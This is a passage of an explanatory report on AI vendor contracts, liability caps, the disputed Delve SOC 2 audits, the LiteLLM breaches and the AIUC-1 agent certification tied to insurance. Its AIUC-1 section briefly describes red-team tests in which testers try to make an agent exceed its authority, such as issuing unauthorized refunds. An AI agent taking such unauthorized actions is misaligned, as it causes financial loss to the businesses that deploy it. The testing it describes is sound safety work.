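These figures are second-hand, and a vendor's standard form may differ from the contract a large customer signs. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) drew on 880 vendor forms and 289 negotiated agreements, also from TermScout, and treated the negotiated agreements as the real measure of what the market accepts. Comparable data on AI contracts would be more informative than the percentages above.

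Academic studies of published terms are consistent with TermScout's figures, though they cover few vendors. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the November 2025 terms of six generative AI services. None of the providers described the quality of their service or gave any assurance about it, and all could change the service without notice. The study focused on terms for consumers, who have even less power to negotiate than the logistics firm.

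### What indemnities cover

Vendors promise to cover some of their customers' losses, but mostly those from intellectual property lawsuits. Anthropic will defend a business customer and pay the judgment if someone alleges that the customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violates an intellectual property right. OpenAI offers similar cover. The logistics firm may be able to pass on a claim that its rebooking agent copied a rival's protected text, but these indemnities don't apply if the agent sends a driver onto a closed road and the driver is hurt.

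Even the intellectual property indemnity has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the indemnity for outputs if it ignored OpenAI's safety features or combined the output with another company's products. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from combining its services with other technology. Most business customers plan to do this, so a lawyer should read the exclusion before anyone relies on the indemnity.

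A customer may also have to indemnify the vendor. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to cover claims related to any application it builds on OpenAI's models. If the logistics firm built its own agent and an injured driver sued OpenAI, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so there would be no limit on what the firm might owe, while its own claim against OpenAI for a faulty service would ordinarily be limited to a year's fees. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

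Makers of AI coding tools use similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to indemnify them against various losses or claims. Colorado has barred some indemnities in AI contracts by statute, and a newer certificate for AI agents comes with insurance. Under the standard terms described here, though, a label does not trigger or enlarge an indemnity.

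### A $5 million loss under a $200,000 cap

In the second year of the contract, the vendor updates the rebooking agent. The agent then books thousands of deliveries for the wrong days, and nobody notices for a week. The logistics firm spends $1 million on emergency freight and refunds and loses $4 million in profit when two large customers leave. The contract caps the vendor's liability at the last year's fees, $200,000, and excludes lost profits.

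The firm's position depends on where the certificate appeared and whether it was genuine. In the last two rows of the table, the vendor warranted the certificate in the order form and agreed that the liability cap would not apply to misrepresentation.

| The certificate | The most the firm can recover |
|---|---|
| On the website only, genuine | $200,000, if the vendor broke some other promise |
| On the website only, false | $200,000, or up to $5 million if the firm proves fraud |
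| Warranted, genuine | $200,000, if the vendor broke some other promise |
| Warranted, false | $5 million, or $1 million if the contract still excludes lost profits |

If the certificate is genuine, the warranty makes no difference, because the vendor promised to be certified and it was. The firm bears at least $4.8 million of the loss, or 96%, and the whole loss if it can't show that the vendor broke any promise. If the failure had come three months into the first year, with monthly billing, the cap would have been $50,000, because both Anthropic and OpenAI base the cap on fees already paid.

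Suppose instead that the certifier had suspended the certificate before the firm signed, because the vendor's staff had stopped reviewing updates. If the certificate appeared only on the vendor's website, the vendor would cite the entire-agreement clause and the liability cap. The firm's best response would be to allege fraud. California law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with American customers, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a company from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud. But the firm would have to prove that the vendor knew its claim to be certified was false or made it recklessly, and that the firm reasonably relied on it. A note in the procurement file that the certificate had replaced part of the risk review would help the firm prove reliance.

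With the warranty, the firm can point to a promise in the contract that was false when the vendor made it. The firm may not need to prove that the vendor lied, depending on how the lawyers worded the exception to the cap. If the exception covers only "fraud", for example, the firm must still prove what the vendor knew.

The firm must still connect the false statement to the loss. Here the connection is fairly strong, since the certifier suspended the certificate over unreviewed updates and an update caused the damage. If the suspension had been for an unpaid invoice, the vendor would argue that the agent would have failed anyway. The firm could reply that it would never have signed with an uncertified vendor, but an arbitrator might not award the full $5 million on that basis. A warranty about measured performance, such as the share of bookings the agent gets right, would avoid most of this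 argument.

### When the buyer is the federal government

A false label costs a vendor more when the customer is a US federal agency. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

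If an agency had bought the rebooking agent for $200,000 because of a false certificate, a court might treat the whole price as the loss. The vendor would then owe three times that, $600,000, plus a penalty for each invoice, even if the agent had never made a mistake. In a kickback case in March 2026, a court awarded about $16.3 million in tripled damages and another $14.7 million in penalties, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

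In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case over the cybersecurity of systems it had sold to federal agencies. The Justice Department alleged that the systems had software vulnerabilities and that Illumina had falsely claimed the software met cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST. The department took the position that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The case began with a former employee's lawsuit, and the settlement did not determine whether Illumina was liable.

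Test results can create the same problem. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests for federally funded roads and submitted data copied from earlier reports. An AI vendor that reused last year's accuracy figures for a new model would run a similar risk if its federal contract required fresh tests.

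A false statement violates the Act only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay, so a certificate that the agency neither required nor cared about may not be material. An honest vendor can also cite a genuine audit as evidence that it believed it complied, unless the auditor's report listed the problem.

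## Delve's disputed certificates and the breaches at LiteLLM

An audit report helps an honest vendor only if someone did the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain security certificates, of giving hundreds of clients reports that no auditor had properly checked. One client was LiteLLM, which makes widely used AI software. Hackers planted malware in that software twice in 2026, first when LiteLLM's certificates came from Delve and again six weeks after LiteLLM announced a replacement.

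### How a SOC 2 report is made

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and a company can add other subjects, such as privacy. The company signs an assertion that its description of its controls is fair, and an accounting firm then tests the controls and writes its opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), which presents the three documents separately, starting with the auditor's report, followed by METR's assertion and then its description of the platform on which it runs evaluations.

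In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a single day, which was August 1, 2025 in METR's report. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Suppose a company requires that employees lose access to its systems on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense, while for a Type 2 report, the auditor also looks up when the company closed some former employees' accounts. The Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures, and the auditor's opinion can be favorable despite a few failures.

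Many vendors call themselves "SOC 2 certified", although the auditor issues an opinion, not a certificate. An older version of LiteLLM's *Data Security* page used the term for its Type 1 report.

Delve and its competitors sell software that gathers evidence for the auditor, such as screenshots, policies and training records. This is a legitimate service that saves clients tedious work. But under the AICPA's standards, the auditor must be independent of the client, design its own tests and reach its own conclusions. The company that prepares the evidence is paid to get clients through the audit, so if it also writes the auditor's conclusions, nobody involved has a reason to report a missing control.

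### The allegations

Delve was two years old when it raised $32 million in July 2025. *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*, the announcement by lead investor Insight Partners, says the company had more than 500 customers. Someone at one of those customers, working with users at others, published the accusations in a post under a pseudonym. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, a commentary by the accounting firm Boulay, dates the post to March 18, 2026.

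DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes a sales call in which Delve promised compliance in about 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. The price for SOC 2 started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. After signing up, the customer found forms that Delve had already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks, and three invented security incidents to serve as a drill. Employees could accept most of this material with a click.

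Delve also gave DeepDelver's employer a trust page that was complete before anyone had done any work. According to DeepDelver, the page listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that had never happened, and it helped the company close deals. DeepDelver's team knew that its security policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. A customer deceived by those policies could sue the company for misrepresentation, and the company could hardly claim that only Delve knew they were inaccurate.

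The most serious allegation, made by DeepDelver, is that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and the audit firms merely signed them. Most of the evidence comes from a December 2025 leak of clients' draft and final reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The main finding, as summarized by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. The accountant Blake Oliver adds in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that 321 of 322 public trust pages allegedly showed the same set of controls.

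Delve denies wrongdoing. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates and says that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. Templates could well explain the matching lists of controls, because every client works toward the same criteria. They explain identical descriptions of hundreds of different companies less well. A conclusion drafted in advance might still be harmless if the auditor later did the tests and changed the draft where necessary. The dispute depends on whether the auditors tested anything, which the leak did not settle. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers.

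Because DeepDelver is anonymous, their motives are hard to judge, and Delve has blamed jealous competitors. But DeepDelver posted links to the leaked reports, so outsiders can check the claims about copying.

### How customers and accountants responded

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names the AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the Delve customers that announced they were moving to rival platforms. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

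*The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a post by the security vendor Lema, describes an AICPA notice about allegations against a compliance company. In it the AICPA threatened to discipline its members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards, were unlicensed, or had not enrolled in peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of the auditor's work. A new firm's first review is ordinarily due about 18 months after it enrolls, so it can issue many reports before anyone checks one. State boards, which license accountants, can go further than the AICPA and take away the right to practice.

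The AICPA has also tightened its oversight. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that firms are doing more SOC 2 work and reviewers need to identify the risks that come with it. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews of SOC 2 work from June 1, 2026. The AICPA has since proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The extra peer review is probably the more useful reform, because better criteria would do little about an auditor who signs without testing.

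### Two compromised releases

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets a company's software send requests to more than 100 AI models through one interface. It handles the passwords and access keys for those models, which makes it an attractive target for hackers. Programmers can download it free from PyPI, a public library of Python software, and businesses can pay for an enterprise version.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
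|---|---|
| March 18 | DeepDelver publishes the allegations against Delve |
| March 24 | LiteLLM discloses malicious versions of its software on PyPI |
| March 30 | LiteLLM announces that it will redo its security labels with Vanta, a rival of Delve |
| May 27 | A LiteLLM configuration file exposes a master key |
| September 8 | LiteLLM announces its new SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| October 10 | An attacker uses the master key |
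| October 21 | The attacker publishes a second malicious release |

In March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran in its release process. Customers who used the official packaged version were unaffected, because it specified the exact version of every component. A careful SOC 2 auditor might have asked how LiteLLM vetted outside tools. But an auditor would probably have counted regular security scans in the company's favor, so it is far from clear that a genuine audit would have prevented this breach.

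LiteLLM paused releases and rebuilt its release process. Its *Security Townhall Updates* describes plans to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace stored credentials with short-lived ones. The company also left Delve and hired Vanta to help it requalify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001.

The new SOC 2 report arrived in September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* mentions an independent auditor but doesn't name it or give the audit's period or scope. It calls the recertification complete but doesn't mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security*, a page that answers buyers' standard questions, lists only SOC 2 Type 2 under audits and certifications. A buyer that requires ISO 27001 should ask for the certificate.

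### The October attack and the new report

According to Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the second breach began when an employee mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the key as one it had to revoke, but never revoked it, and the key still worked 136 days later.

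With it, the attacker got into the agent system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The system needed only enough access to propose code changes, but this token gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers, then pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the software.

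Normally, an authorized engineer had to start a release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

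The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected companies was probably much smaller. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the malicious version. LiteLLM reported that customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

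The new SOC 2 report was in force by then only by custom, since buyers usually treat a report as current for about a year, although it has no formal expiry date. Strictly speaking, no SOC 2 report is ever in force, because the auditor gives an opinion about a period that has already ended.

It is unclear from LiteLLM's announcements whether the report covered the release process. Customers can check the system description in the report, which LiteLLM provides through its trust center. Even if the auditor tested release approvals, the audit could not have caught the change, because LiteLLM relaxed the rule about six weeks after announcing the report.

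The unrevoked key is a fairer test of the audit. If the audit period began after LiteLLM hired Vanta, it lasted at most just over five months, and LiteLLM exposed the key about two months in. An auditor who asked for a list of security incidents and checked the follow-up on each could have found that the key still worked. But auditors check only samples, and LiteLLM may have left an experimental system out of the description.

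The breach under the disputed certificate came through another organization's tool, and the breach after the new report came through LiteLLM's own errors. That is discouraging for anyone who expected genuine audits to prevent breaches, but two incidents can't show whether audits make breaches less likely. A false report does a different kind of damage because it deprives buyers of the list of failed tests, which they could have used to ask for repairs or choose another vendor.

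Since the attack, LiteLLM has also brought in Trail of Bits, a company that examines software for security flaws. In a post listed for November 23, LiteLLM said this work had helped harden its product and that fixes were on the way. Such a review examines the software itself, which a SOC 2 auditor may barely look at.

### The lawsuits over Mercor's data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train AI models, so it holds personal data about many contractors. In late March it confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, and contractors sued over the exposure of their data. The certificates could matter differently for each company involved.

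Mercor is the obvious defendant, because it collected the data and chose the software. It could argue that it acted reasonably by picking a supplier with a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. That argument works only if somebody at Mercor checked those documents before installing LiteLLM, and engineers often download free packages without telling the procurement department. The contractors could also respond that Mercor should have limited what a compromised package could access, regardless of its maker's credentials.

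LiteLLM could offer its certificates as evidence that it took security seriously. But if its Delve reports rested on invented evidence, the contractors could use them to show that it treated security as paperwork. They would need LiteLLM's own records to prove this, since the allegations about Delve's other clients are weak evidence of what LiteLLM's staff did. LiteLLM could reasonably argue that it had no time to replace its auditor, because DeepDelver's post appeared only six days before the March disclosure.

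The contractors would still have to connect any false statement to the theft. Fake board minutes, for example, were not how malware got into a security scanner. The contractors would have a stronger case if LiteLLM had claimed a control it lacked, such as a rule that its release process use only approved versions of outside tools.

A business that lost money could also sue LiteLLM, but its contract may block or limit the claim. The free version of LiteLLM comes with a standard open-source license that disclaims warranties and liability, while a paying customer's rights would depend on its own agreement. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a briefing from the security research company IANS, warns that if the labels are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A Delve client that promised its own customers a valid SOC 2 report may have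 unknowingly broken that promise, and would then have to recover its losses from Delve or the auditor.

Delve is the hardest company for the contractors to hold liable. They had no contract with it and had probably never heard of it, so to win they would need a legal rule that makes those responsible for a certificate liable to third parties.

### When a certifier is liable to strangers

American law has such rules, but they are narrow. The leading case is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.*, which a California appeals court decided in 1969. Zayda Hanberry was injured when she slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes, which she had bought partly because they carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, told readers that it satisfied itself that the products advertised there were good. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

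The trial judge threw out her case against Hearst. The appeals court revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, to encourage people to buy them. It rejected strict liability because Hearst would then have had to pay even if the design was sound and only one pair had a manufacturing defect, though Hearst had never claimed to examine each pair.

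Three sections of the Restatement (Second) set out when a careless certifier may be liable.

| Section | Harm covered | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| § 311 | Physical harm | The certifier carelessly gave false information, and someone's reasonable reliance on it led to the injury. |
| § 324A | Physical harm to people or property | The certifier took on a service that it should have seen was needed to protect others, and did it carelessly. |
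| § 552 | Financial loss | The certifier carelessly supplied false information for use in business, and the claimant belongs to the limited group it was meant to guide. |

Hanberry's claim fits § 311 because she read the seal and relied on it. The worker whose foot the forklift crushed never saw the vendor's certificate, but § 311 also protects people the certifier should expect to be endangered when someone else relies on the certificate. The worker could argue that the logistics firm bought the forklifts because of the certificate.

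Section 324A can apply even if the victim did not rely on the certifier. The claimant can instead show that the certifier's carelessness increased the danger, or that the certifier took over a safety duty the vendor owed the victim. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a claim proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company that had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

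A certifier's legal risk therefore depends heavily on what it agreed to check. A laboratory that certified the forklift's stopping distance would struggle to explain why it missed bad brakes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could reply that it had agreed to examine management procedures, not brakes. So a certifier that tests the product takes on more legal risk than one that reads documents. If certifiers can't charge enough to cover that risk, they will prefer to sell the less informative label.

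Neither section on physical harm fits the Mercor contractors' situation, because data theft is ordinarily not a physical injury. Section 552 covers financial loss, but only for people who relied on the information in a business transaction, and the contractors did not read a SOC 2 report before deciding to work for Mercor.

A business that bought software because of a SOC 2 report has a better claim. These reports are meant for restricted readers, typically the vendor's current and prospective customers, and the auditor knows that the vendor will show them the report. The logistics firm that bought the rebooking agent could argue that it belonged to the limited group that § 552 describes. The auditor would respond that it never knew of this particular buyer and that the report included a warning about its limits.

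In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), investors sued an auditor after relying on its audit of a computer company's accounts. California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, although people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The court worried that one mistake could make an auditor liable for losses far out of proportion to its fault, especially since the client controls most of the information. It allowed a wider group to sue for fraud, so an auditor that signed conclusions it knew nobody had tested would be much more exposed to liability than one that was only careless.

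Delve says it certified nothing, which gives it a further defense. If it only supplied software and templates, claimants would have to sue the audit firms. But DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the reports' conclusions, and if so, a court could treat it as a source of the false information no matter who signed them. European law handles certifiers' liability differently, through the rules on CE marking and product liability.

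### When the certified company pays

Lawsuits by strangers are a weak check on certifiers, and vendors can choose the certifier they pay. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman studied what can happen under those conditions, using the example of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Adverse selection is when an offer attracts the wrong customers, as when sick people are the keenest to buy health insurance. Edelman suspected that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and that TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out.

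Edelman checked which of roughly half a million popular websites held the seal in early 2006 and compared them with ratings from SiteAdvisor. That service used automated tests to find sites that sent spam or offered harmful downloads, among other problems. It rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise only because simple hobby pages are harmless and seldom buy seals.

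TRUSTe's reasonable objection was that it certified privacy practices and SiteAdvisor measured something else. A site can flood people with email and still describe this accurately in its privacy policy. But few visitors would have understood a "trust" seal to cover only privacy practices.

Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and found that its sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so payment by the certified company can't be the whole explanation. A certifier paid by vendors can still be useful if it rejects enough applicants.

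The FTC acted against TRUSTe in November 2014. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called it a nonprofit. It agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks and its status.

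The FTC did not have to prove that any visitor had lost money, which makes this kind of case much easier to bring than a suit under § 552. But the case rested on what TRUSTe had said about its checks, so a certifier that openly promised very little could have sold the same seals lawfully. The payment was less than $200 for each missed check and came nearly two years after the last one.

The evidence on TRUSTe is old and concerns consumer websites. Enterprise buyers can do better than consumers because they have purchasing departments to read the reports, but DeepDelver's account suggests that AI vendors face similar incentives. The outside verifiers proposed in California's SB 813 raise the same question of who should pay them. DeepDelver's company chose Delve because it was cheap and quick and because well-known startups used it. When employees worried that the prefilled evidence would not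 pass an audit, Delve told them that none of its clients had ever failed one.

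## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answering questions. AIUC also tests agents against the standard, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for vendors that pass. Its founders argue that the insurance business gives it a stronger reason to fail bad applicants, because it would lose money if a certified product caused harm.

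AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, launched a certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

### What the standard requires

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC supplied the full list with its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

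Six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test the agent itself. They test for vulnerability to attack, harmful outputs, answers on subjects outside the agent's job, hallucinations (invented statements), unsafe use of other software, and any other risks the vendor has listed. Most of the other requirements call for technical safeguards or documents.

| Type of requirement | Example | What the vendor has to show |
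|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Testers try to make the agent take unauthorized actions | Results from the agent itself |
| Technical safeguard | The agent can reach only the data its task needs | Settings, code or logs |
| Document | A plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money | The plan, with the names of those responsible |

AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The vendor shows which payment tools the agent may use, how large or frequent its transactions can be, and what it has done so far. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could approve the same vendor's refund procedures without such a test.

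In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. This applies more to the two society requirements, on cyberattacks and on catastrophic misuse such as biological weapons, because both let a vendor "implement or document" guardrails. The safety requirements include three of the outside tests.

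### Who tests and who audits

AIUC runs the technical tests, and an outside firm audits the vendor's controls. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Others have followed, including Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says that auditors must review the live product's code, configuration and logs.

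AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can seek accreditation from a separate body. Schellman says AIUC's team identifies gaps in a vendor's safeguards, helps the vendor fix them, and then runs the tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is not allowed to give such advice. AIUC's help probably makes agents safer, but it means that AIUC tests safeguards it helped design.

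A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. A vendor that updates its agent weekly would release about 13 versions between tests, compared with about 50 between ISO surveillance audits. But the security company Mindgard, in *AIUC-1 Explained*, found no published procedure for handling a failed retest. A buyer could use the contract to require the vendor to report any failure and fix it by a set date.

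The vendor chooses which agent to certify, so buyers have to check which one the certificate covers. KPMG (2026), for example, announced an AIUC-1 certificate for one platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 tests. That certificate provides no evidence about the firm's other AI tools.

### The policy ElevenLabs bought

ElevenLabs makes voice agents that answer phones, book appointments and sell products for other companies. In February 2026 it announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs told customers that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment", but didn't say how many they passed. Even a 99% pass rate would mean about 58 failures, which could be anything from mispronounced names to leaked bank details. According to Limebear's guide *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters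 for enterprise AI trust*, published by ElevenLabs, certified companies receive an audit report with a full breakdown of results, so a buyer can ask for it.

The policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that the policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. ElevenLabs' announcement does not name the insurer or give the policy's limit or exclusions. AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million at its launch, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs may have bought less.

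The test results also affect the price of the insurance. A vendor picks the few risks that worry it most, and the insurer uses the agent's score to set the terms. AIUC doesn't appear to have published a formula, so it is unclear how much a better score lowers the price.

ElevenLabs says its agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". The comparison also applies to liability, because an employer generally remains liable for what its employees do at work, whether or not it has insurance.

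Customers can seek certificates for agents they build on ElevenLabs' platform, and the company advertises that they start with up to 75% of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. ElevenLabs' insurance policy may not cover its customers, though. A customer would need to read the policy to see whether it is named as an insured party.

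The insurance tied to AIUC-1 is a separate product that a certified company may or may not buy. A policy normally protects the company that bought it, and a disappointed customer can't simply claim on it. Some vendors' marketing overstates this coverage. Fini, which sells customer-service agents, states on its page *AIUC-1* that the standard is backed by insurance, so an agent's conformance "carries a financial guarantee".

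### Gaps in ordinary business insurance

Until recently, most vendors relied on general business policies that didn't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. An AIUC study found that silent AI risks were concentrated in policies for cyber incidents, directors' liability, general liability and technology companies' professional errors, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC benefits if companies worry about such gaps, but experts from insurers and universities co-wrote the study.

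Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, which it defines broadly as trained systems that can create content or responses. Insurers call these "ISO forms" after Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

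Coverage depends heavily on how an exclusion is worded. If a rebooking agent built on a language model sent a driver onto a closed road and the driver was hurt, Verisk's exclusion could leave the vendor without cover. The same exclusion might not apply to software that only detects obstacles for a forklift, because that software creates no content in the usual sense. A clause as broad as Berkley's would exclude both.

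The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also be reducing cover through revised forms and narrower definitions, which are harder to spot than a single explicit exclusion. The insurer Chubb advises companies to assume that AI could make their cover ambiguous and to check, for instance, whether an AI error counts as part of their "professional services".

Some insurers, by contrast, offer explicit AI cover. CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Armilla, a specialist in AI liability, covers both vendors and the companies that use their products (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). Vendors can therefore still buy protection, but they may need to buy it separately and answer more questions about their products.

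### Would an insurer certify more honestly?

An insurer that approves a dangerous agent has to pay the resulting claims, whereas an ordinary certifier collects its fee whether or not the product later causes harm. A certifier that approves too many bad products may lose its reputation, but that can take years, as TRUSTe's history suggests. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses this reasoning to argue for mandatory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

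Insurers can also shut businesses out of a market by refusing to cover them. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers that lack liability insurance, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If large companies refused to buy uninsured AI agents, insurers could keep a dangerous agent out of much of the market. No such rule exists for AI agents today, so a vendor that an insurer rejects can still sell its product.

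Insurers normally set prices by studying past claims, but ElevenLabs announced its policy less than ten months ago, so there has been little time for claims to arise. AIUC generates evidence through testing instead, which is better than waiting for accidents. The tests show how often an agent fails, but provide little information about what each failure costs. An agent that invents an answer once in a thousand calls may do almost no harm if callers ask about opening hours, but a lot if they ask about the terms of a loan.

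Cyber insurance, a similar product, developed over about 20 years without giving insurers a reliable way to verify customers' controls, according to CSIS. AIUC may do better because it tests the agent directly, but it will take several years of claims to find out whether high-scoring agents cause smaller losses.

Policy limits are low relative to the potential losses. AIUC markets its insurance on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). A $50 million policy would cover a quarter of that. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, and one faulty update could lead thousands of customers to claim against the same policy in the same week. AIUC warns of a related danger in its filing, which is that reliance on a few certifiers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

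An insurer whose loss is capped at $50 million has no direct financial reason to care whether an agent could cause $60 million of damage or $6 billion, so its incentive to prevent accidents is weakest for the largest ones, where the public has the most at stake. The cap matters less for routine errors, because most claims would probably be far below $50 million, and partial cover is better than none.

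Zeltser's main concern is a conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and often got inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC.

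How much claims would hurt AIUC depends on who pays them. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and arranges policies on behalf of other companies, including Beazley. In that arrangement, AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the claims are. As an invented example, a vendor pays a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $20,000. If the agent then causes a covered loss of $5 million, the insurer pays it, and AIUC loses at most its commission and some future business. AIUC's incentive to prevent claims could therefore be much weaker than the insurer's.

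If certified agents produced too many claims, the insurer, Beazley, could still demand harder tests or stop offering cover, and AIUC would lose much of what makes its certificate distinctive. Delve's customers did not have this check, but it works only after losses have mounted, and only for vendors that buy the insurance. AIUC can also certify an uninsured vendor, in which case no one risks money on the result.

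An insurer with its own money at stake mainly needs to know how risky an agent is, and has less reason to tell buyers. It could charge a risky vendor a high premium, exclude the most dangerous uses from coverage and still let the vendor display the certificate. Buyers would then see the same certificate on a safe agent and a barely acceptable one. Publishing each agent's test results, or at least its premium relative to similar products, would give buyers some of the insurer's information. Without this, I would trust the insurer's price more than AIUC's certificate, which is usually all that buyers see.

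### Insurance after an accident

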